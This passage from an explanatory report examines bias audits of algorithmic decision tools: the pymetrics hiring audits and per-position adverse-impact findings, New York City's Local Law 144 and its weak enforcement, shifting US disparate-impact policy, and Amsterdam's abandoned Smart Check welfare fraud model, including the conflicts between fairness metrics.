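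pymetrics paid for the audit by Wilson and colleagues, in which a Northeastern University team checked whether the company did what it said. The money went to the university as a grant, all of it before the auditors delivered their findings, and the contract let them publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, though it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

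In the summer of 2020, the auditors read the source code and the records of seven completed client projects. They confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also posed as a dishonest client and entered manipulated data about current staff, but could not get a biased model past the test. Game results were missing more often for some groups than others, so the auditors tried several ways of filling them in, none of which changed the outcome much.

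The auditors found one weak point in the software, which was that it didn't stop a pymetrics data scientist from uploading a model without running the test. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The audit had a narrow scope, which the paper discloses. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to examine groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. They did not assess whether the games predict job performance. They also did not examine the company's yearly re-testing of released models on real applicants, although they relied on it to address their concern that past players in the test set might differ from the people who apply for a particular job.

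### What the average hid

Bommasani and colleagues studied how pymetrics's software performed in use, using the company's records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings. They treated "not recommended" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to read those the software did not recommend.

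Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. But the federal guidelines concern individual jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants.

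| Group | Recommended overall | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

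The researchers tested far fewer than 1,746 positions because they followed EEOC guidance and left out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

An average can hide this. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
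| Finance | 36 of 100 (36%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 216 of 400 (54%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.90 |

The finance model fails badly, with a z of 3.4, but three quarters of the applications are for the warehouse job, where the rates are equal. Anyone who sees only the bottom row will therefore miss the disparity. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the case where the warehouse model favours Black applicants. The two disparities can then cancel out, which hides them completely.

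Pooling can also create a disparity that no individual job has. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from every group and another accepts 20%. If 300 of 400 white applicants apply for the first job and the rest for the second, while 300 of 400 Black applicants apply for the second and the rest for the first, the pooled rates are 65% and 35%, a ratio of 0.54. The disparity in individual jobs can therefore be larger or smaller than the pooled disparity.

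The disparities in the pymetrics data were visible only when each position was examined separately. When positions were grouped by occupation, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.79 for Asian applicants (across ten positions) and 0.65 for Black applicants (across eight). If the affected group had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group in every position with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

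The share of applications affected is much higher than the share of positions affected, partly because some positions attract far more applicants than others. The significance test probably widens this difference, since it detects a given gap more easily where many people apply. Some positions with few applicants may have equally low ratios that the test cannot confirm.

### Chance findings and missing data

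Testing hundreds of positions creates a problem of its own, because some will look significant by luck. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions flagged. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups really had equal chances. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

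p-value at rank k ≤ (k / number of tests) × 0.05.

It then keeps every result up to that rank. With 100 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.0005 and the tenth smallest with 0.005. Both thresholds are much stricter than the usual 0.05.

Without the correction, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 46 showed it against Hispanic applicants. With the correction, those numbers fell to 82 and 6. Of the 82, about four at most should be false alarms on average. The researchers note that the uncorrected results may still matter to enforcement, since an investigator looking at a single employer has no reason to correct for hundreds of others.

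About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it and applicants can decline to answer. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and had to drop positions with too few applicants of known race. This is a good argument that the totals are too low, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction because the employers and applicants who supplied the data may differ from those who did not.

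The study also applies an American standard to many decisions that American law may not cover. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, and over half gave no country.

The study does not establish why models that were supposed to pass the test before release failed it afterwards. A likely cause is a mismatch between the past players in the test set and the actual applicants, which Wilson and colleagues had worried about. Differences in cutoffs may also have contributed, since pymetrics tested at percentiles of the score while Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed score of 0.5. pymetrics told the auditors that it replaced any released model that failed its yearly re-test, but the study does not report how many failing models pymetrics withdrew.

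The study also has no data on whom the employers would have chosen without the models, whom they finally hired, or how well those people performed, so it can't show whether the models were worse than the alternative. It can't show whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well either, which matters to whether the disparities were illegal. Stanford HAI claims in its summary that such tools "increase racial bias", which goes beyond the evidence. The study found substantial disparities in the software's recommendations, but human recruiters might have produced larger or smaller ones.

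### Rejected everywhere

The impact ratio compares groups, so it cannot detect when every employer rejects the same person. This can happen when many employers use one vendor. The vendor pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, and 12 of the games were common to all positions. In 42 cases, different companies shared the same model, so an applicant it rejected for one company was certain to get the same recommendation at another.

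Bommasani and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing the share of applicants rejected from every position they applied to with the share expected if each position decided independently. If three employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, all three would reject 0.4³ = 6.4% of applicants. The researchers did the same calculation with the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied to.

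For every number of applications, the share of people who received no recommendation was higher than independent decisions would have produced. Of the roughly 36,000 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% expected from four independent decisions at the overall average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among those who applied to ten positions, the figure was 4%, but that was only about 20 of 522 people.

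The excess could arise because some applicants are weaker candidates, whom independent employers would also tend to reject. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. There, the share rejected everywhere closely matched the independent baseline. This comparison is limited because the experiment's designers made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, so their results would be correlated even without a shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality, and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection but not the one on adverse impact.

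In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people apply to only a handful of related jobs. When the researchers drew positions from a more realistic set for each person, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

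Employers can't monitor this because each one sees only its own applicants, but the vendor can. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data. They also want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, partly because their own findings may discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily.

### What New York City requires

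New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

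The audit must report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios as described above. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor computes the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest share.

The median is convenient because employers use different cutoffs, but it may be far from the one a given employer uses. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.85. If an employer interviews only the top 10%, about 11.8% and 8.3% get through, and the ratio is 0.70.

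An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Bommasani and colleagues say the official example of the calculation appears to merge all the data, and they warn that this blurs distinctions between jobs and employers that their own study found essential. An employer can even post an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some underlying results. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

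When there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data", which the rules barely define. One audit gave made-up applicants random scores, which in a large sample will usually produce an impact ratio near 1, whatever the real tool does. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that the rules leave many such choices to auditors, including how they get access to the algorithm and what evidence they collect. Because the audit is annual, a vendor can also change the model before the next audit is due.

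Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure and meets the law's other requirements, although it may still violate other discrimination laws. The published ratio is therefore not a guardrail. The city's approach relies on applicants avoiding unfair employers and on employers caring about their reputations. Applicants can ask for a different assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

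### Who publishes, and what they report

Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies to a tool only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can use the same software and disagree about whether the law applies, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

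For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as though they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not use automated hiring tools, some may have decided that their tools fall outside the law's definition, and others may have sent notices by email. The paper uses the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is violating the law or exempt from it.

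Employers have a financial incentive to decide that the law does not apply to them. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The incentive is strongest for employers with bad results, so the published audits probably show better results than the tools produce in general.

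The published results are mixed. Wright and colleagues found that about 96% of the impact ratios in their sample were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. Small groups also produce low ratios by chance, and the law does not require a significance test. The audits with low ratios therefore deserve a closer look, but they do not show that 53% of the tools discriminate.

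Missing data make the ratios less certain still. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move the results. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S were selected, and x further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x).

Suppose an audit reports that 100 of 200 Asian applicants advanced and that the most-selected group also has a rate of 50%, so the reported ratio is 1. If another 100 applicants are of unknown race, the Asian selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33 if the other group's rate stays fixed. In the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed enough information could have been below 0.8. The researchers say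 this case is unlikely. When they instead spread the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This approach is poorly suited to hiring software because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved, let alone whether the law covers it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study, and a year later Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions.

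In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the department's enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

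The gap between the two counts suggests that few violations are known because the department did little to look for them, though the 17 are only potential violations and the department may not have missed 16 real ones. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures for handling cases and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, though DCI sells the audits the law requires and benefits if employers take that advice. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

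### The case for a cheap test

Despite these problems, the four-fifths rule is useful as a first check. Anyone who has the number of applicants and the number selected in each group can do or repeat the calculation, without access to the model or knowledge of who would have done the job well. The same test applies to a game, a résumé filter or a human interviewer. A fixed limit also gives developers a definite target, as it did for pymetrics, and makes a bad result harder to explain away.

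The test is useful for deciding which models to examine. In the pymetrics data, it narrowed 772 positions to 82 in which a gap against Black applicants was both large and unlikely to be due to chance. Someone could then check what the games measured for those 82 positions and whether another model would have worked as well. Doing this for all 1,746 positions would have been impractical.

Passing the four-fifths rule is much weaker evidence than failing it. A lottery would pass, even though it ignores whether candidates can do the job. A developer can also tune a model to a ratio of 0.81, just above the threshold, and do nothing more. Equal selection rates are only one definition of fairness, and some of the others conflict with it. These limitations matter less if a low ratio leads to an investigation and a high one doesn't rule out further scrutiny. Local Law 144 provides for neither, so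 the follow-up has to come from elsewhere, traditionally from federal discrimination law.

### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has been withdrawing from that role. In 2025, President Trump questioned disparate-impact liability in Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", including liability under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

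On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) describes the change in the Courthouse News Service report *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. Previously, someone challenging a hiring practice had to show that it caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer could respond that the practice served a legitimate business purpose, and the challenger then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

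The opinion makes each step harder for the challenger. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless proved otherwise. Challengers would have to show that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity, and that their alternative would serve the employer equally well. In the office's view, disparate-impact law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

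The office's main objection is that the guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". pymetrics illustrates this concern. Its models never used an applicant's race, but its staff compared the models' results across racial groups when choosing among them, and might pass over a more accurate model to meet the limit. Supporters of disparate-impact law can answer that a test of intent works poorly for software, because a model trained on an employer's current staff can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Nothing in the study by Bommasani and colleagues suggests that anyone at pymetrics or its clients intended to disadvantage a group. If the law required intent, it would not cover most disparities of this kind, however large.

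An opinion from the Justice Department does not repeal Title VII or bind the courts, so private lawsuits remain possible. But federal agencies are acting on the same view. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The four-fifths rule comes from the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines, and by October the agency had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

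Some states are tightening their rules instead. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). National employers may therefore still have reason to calculate impact ratios, even if federal agencies no longer ask for them.

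The data needed for such checks may become scarcer. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they never contained impact ratios, but the commission had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Local Law 144 takes its racial and sex categories from these reports, so New York City may now have to write its own list.

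## Fairness in welfare checks: Amsterdam's fraud model

The impact ratio compares only how often a system selects each group. If a welfare office investigates more migrants than citizens, the ratio can't show whether this is because more of the migrants' applications contained mistakes, as the office might argue. For that, auditors usually turn to error rates, which measure how often the system is wrong about each group, as Weerts explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. There are several error rates, and which group is worse off can depend on which one is used.

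Amsterdam ran into that disagreement with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city picked a fairness measure, found that the model did badly on it, and repaired the model. It then tried the model on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it. The city gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its own data, so outsiders can redo much of the analysis.

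### What the model did

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review and two partners. The city designed its fraud model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found a real problem, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

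Amsterdam had reason to be careful. Dutch officials using an algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefits fraud. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, number of registered addresses and earlier benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so staff can see what raised a particular score. A score above 0.56 sent the application to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, an employee there first checked whether the case deserved investigation,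 a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. A wrong flag therefore meant scrutiny and perhaps a late payment, but not an automatic refusal.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using their outcomes as the right answers. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, identifies two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that staff had to use subjective judgement to label a case "investigation worthy". More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The model learned from people who had already looked suspicious, although the city planned to use it on all applicants.

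### Four measures, two answers

Lighthouse Reports published four fairness figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model. These are enough to calculate the outcomes per 1,000 applicants in each group, to within rounding error.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
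| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

Each of the four measures divides one part of this table by another.

- Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. It flagged 35% of Dutch applicants (346 of 1,000) and 53% of non-Dutch applicants.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus precision. It was 40% for Dutch applicants (137 of 346) and 33% for non-Dutch applicants.
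- The false positive rate is the share of people not worth investigating whom the model flags anyway. It was 26% for Dutch applicants (137 of 530) and 44% for non-Dutch applicants.
- The false positive share is the number of wrong flags divided by everyone in the group. It was 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants.

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures. Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. All four figures are correct. An investigator opening a flagged file would care about the false discovery rate, while an honest applicant would care about the false positive rate.

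The table also shows that the model was a weak predictor for both groups. A flag raised the chance that an applicant was worth investigating from 47% to 60% for Dutch applicants, and only from 60% to 67% for non-Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam's staff considered how a groundless investigation affects an applicant and chose the false positive share to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports choosing a metric according to what a flag leads to. Missed cases may matter most if the flag triggers only a second look, while false positives matter most if it leads to detention. Amsterdam's flag falls between these cases because it triggered a second look that could be intrusive. Weerts notes that Dutch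 discrimination law counts being selected for a check as a disadvantage even when no penalty follows.

The choice was also practical, because a city can calculate the false positive share from the outcomes of flagged cases alone. To calculate the false positive rate, it also needs the right answer for people nobody investigated. In the journalists' tables, an unflagged applicant counted as correctly cleared if caseworkers had also seen no need for an investigation, which is weaker evidence than an investigation that found nothing.

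But equal false positive shares don't give honest people equal protection. If p is the share of a group that is worth investigating, then

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

Suppose the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%. Only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so their false positive rate would still have been 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants, even though the city's measure would have been equal for both groups. This matters much less when few people in either group have made mistakes, because nearly all applicants are then not worth investigating and the two measures are almost the same.

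### Why the measures conflict

Researchers worked out the mathematics during an American dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that equally reliable ratings must produce unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data, which came from a Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

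The proof rearranges the precision formula given earlier for the chatbot filter. With p for the base rate, PPV for precision, TPR for sensitivity and FPR for the false positive rate, it becomes

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

The second factor is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. Amsterdam's figures fit the formula as follows.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 47% | 60% |
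| p / (1 − p) | 0.888 | 1.482 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| Sensitivity, TPR | 0.444 | 0.592 |
| Product, FPR | 26% | 44% |

If the model had the same precision and sensitivity for both groups, the second and third factors would be identical, and the non-Dutch false positive rate would be 1.482 / 0.888 = 1.67 times the Dutch one. The actual ratio was 1.70. The difference in base rates is therefore enough to produce nearly the whole gap, and no adjustment that kept precision and sensitivity equal could have closed it.

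Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They start from three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group. People who are worth investigating must have the same average score in both groups, here called y, and people who are not must also have the same average score in both groups, x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

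x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If two groups have the same x and y, this can hold for both only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0). The result doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human caseworkers too.

### What the theorem leaves open

Chouldechova's result shows that precision, sensitivity and false positive rate cannot all be exactly equal across groups when base rates differ and the model makes some false accusations. Two of them can still be equal. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, for example, that groups with different base rates can have equal precision and equal sensitivity if their false positive rates are allowed to differ.

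Improving a model on one fairness measure does not always make it worse on another. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict by comparing it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. As a counterexample, an invented model has Amsterdam's base rates, a precision of 60% for Dutch applicants and 66% for non-Dutch applicants, and a sensitivity of 53% and 47% respectively. Its other figures can be calculated from these.

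| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap (points) | Gap in the city's first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 53% | 47% | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 34% | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 36% | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| Share flagged | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 18.5 |
| False positive share | 17% | 14% | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Every gap is smaller than in the city's model. No theorem rules out such a model, though Amsterdam's data may not have supported one. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows more generally that many models can come close to equality on all three of Chouldechova's measures, even when base rates differ moderately. Under a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, the gaps can all shrink towards zero only as base rates converge or predictions approach perfection. The two results are consistent because a gap of five or six points is still some way from zero.

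The law may be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. The simplest way to shift these figures is to set a separate threshold for each group, but that makes nationality an explicit factor in the decision. According to Weerts, Dutch law allows this only in a few specific cases. Separate thresholds can also close a gap without helping anyone who was wrongly flagged. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a lower threshold for one group raises its false positive rate to match the other group's 26.9%, so the model wrongly flags more people.

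### Were the base rates real?

All of this assumes that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones were worth investigating. Those rates are too high to represent ordinary applicants. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates that advised the city, put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. Honest mistakes would add to that, but not enough to reach 60%.

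Even the difference between the groups could come from how caseworkers chose whom to investigate. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 50 in each group have made a serious mistake. Caseworkers refer 64 Dutch and 50 non-Dutch applicants to investigators, who find problems with 30 in each group. The records show base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, although the true rate is 5% in both groups. A model trained on those records would learn to treat characteristics common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of risk, because caseworkers had referred Dutch applicants on weaker grounds.

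Amsterdam has some evidence for this. The city's bias check found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, while the first version of Smart Check did the reverse, wrongly flagging non-Dutch nationals and men more often. Other explanations are possible, including real differences between the groups and investigators who judged some applicants more harshly. Weerts stresses that nobody can tell from the data alone which explanation is correct. If the true base rates were equal, though, the theorem would pose no obstacle in live use, and the apparent conflict between the measures would come from the training data.

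### The repair

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. The gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants was about 30%, and the gap between men and women was 14%. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they fixed these gaps.

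Amsterdam turned to reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. In the standard version, the weights remove the statistical link between group and outcome. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 50. Each of the 60 non-Western cases therefore gets a weight of 50/60, or about 0.83, and each of the 40 Western cases gets 50/40, or 1.25. Among people not worth investigating, the weights are reversed. The model then trains on data in which both groups appear equally likely to be worth investigating. Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

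On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the team could continue because the model "was fair".

However, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't tested for parenthood, so its staff missed the second increase. They also did not try to correct the gap between men and women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

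The city also had an earlier warning that fairness methods "don't always deliver on their promises". A study completed there in 2020 reached this conclusion after comparing several methods, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* from the Dutch statistics office, CBS. How much the methods reduced accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

### The live pilot

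Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both disparities had reversed since the first tests. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did, although it was meant to reduce the number investigated, and it was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

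In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. Some of the team had wanted about another year to refine the model. But De Koning conceded that they could not say "definitely" that it did not discriminate.

The published accounts disagree on dates. The city's Algorithm Register says the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* places the end of the project in autumn 2024, a year after Groot Wassink's announcement. More importantly, the accounts disagree on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city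 nothing to compare it with. According to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checks the model's label, which might be the review the Pulitzer Center article describes. If nobody screened the same applications independently, the finding that Smart Check did no better than caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

The city and the journalists also give different impressions of the consultation. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) says the Participation Council gave "valuable input". The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. But in March 2022, a year before the pilot was due to start, it also wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still says it treated groups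 more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff did.

### Why the repair did not last

The rise in investigations is the easier failure to explain. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 30%, roughly midway between Smart Check's figures for the two groups. If half of all applicants are worth investigating, as in the training data, 63% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are, it flags 31% of all applicants, and only 8% of those flags are correct. The pilot's results were better than that, probably because ordinary applications are easier to clear than ones that have already aroused suspicion. But the calculation shows why a threshold of 0.56 could suit past investigations and be too low for applicants in general. Lighthouse Reports reaches the same conclusion and adds that raising the threshold would have been an easy fix.

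The reversed disparities are harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected. They cancelled a link between nationality and mistakes in the investigated cases. If that link was weaker or absent among ordinary applicants, the correction would have biased the model against Dutch nationals. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had not reweighted for gender. Explaining that reversal would require some further connection, such as inputs related to both gender and nationality.

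Chance could explain part of the disparity. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the 800 women and 72 of the 800 men. Women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the z-score would be only 1.3, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. If both counts doubled, it would be about 2. A pilot of this size could detect a large disparity, but it was too small to measure a moderate one precisely or to check subgroups such as migrant women.

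Drift is another possible explanation, since the test applications dated from April 2021 to March 2022 and the live ones from 2023. Investigators may also have judged cases differently once their conclusions affected real people. The records are also imperfect. When the city re-ran its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

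Investigating a random sample of applicants would have distinguished between some of these explanations, because it gives the true base rate and both error rates for all applicants. Weerts calls this the ideal, but data specialists at Dutch public bodies gave her several objections. Inspectors dislike checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong, and the sample has to be very large where mistakes are rare. At a base rate of 3%, a thousand investigations would find about 30 real cases, and the other 970 people would have been investigated unnecessarily.

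### Failure or safeguard

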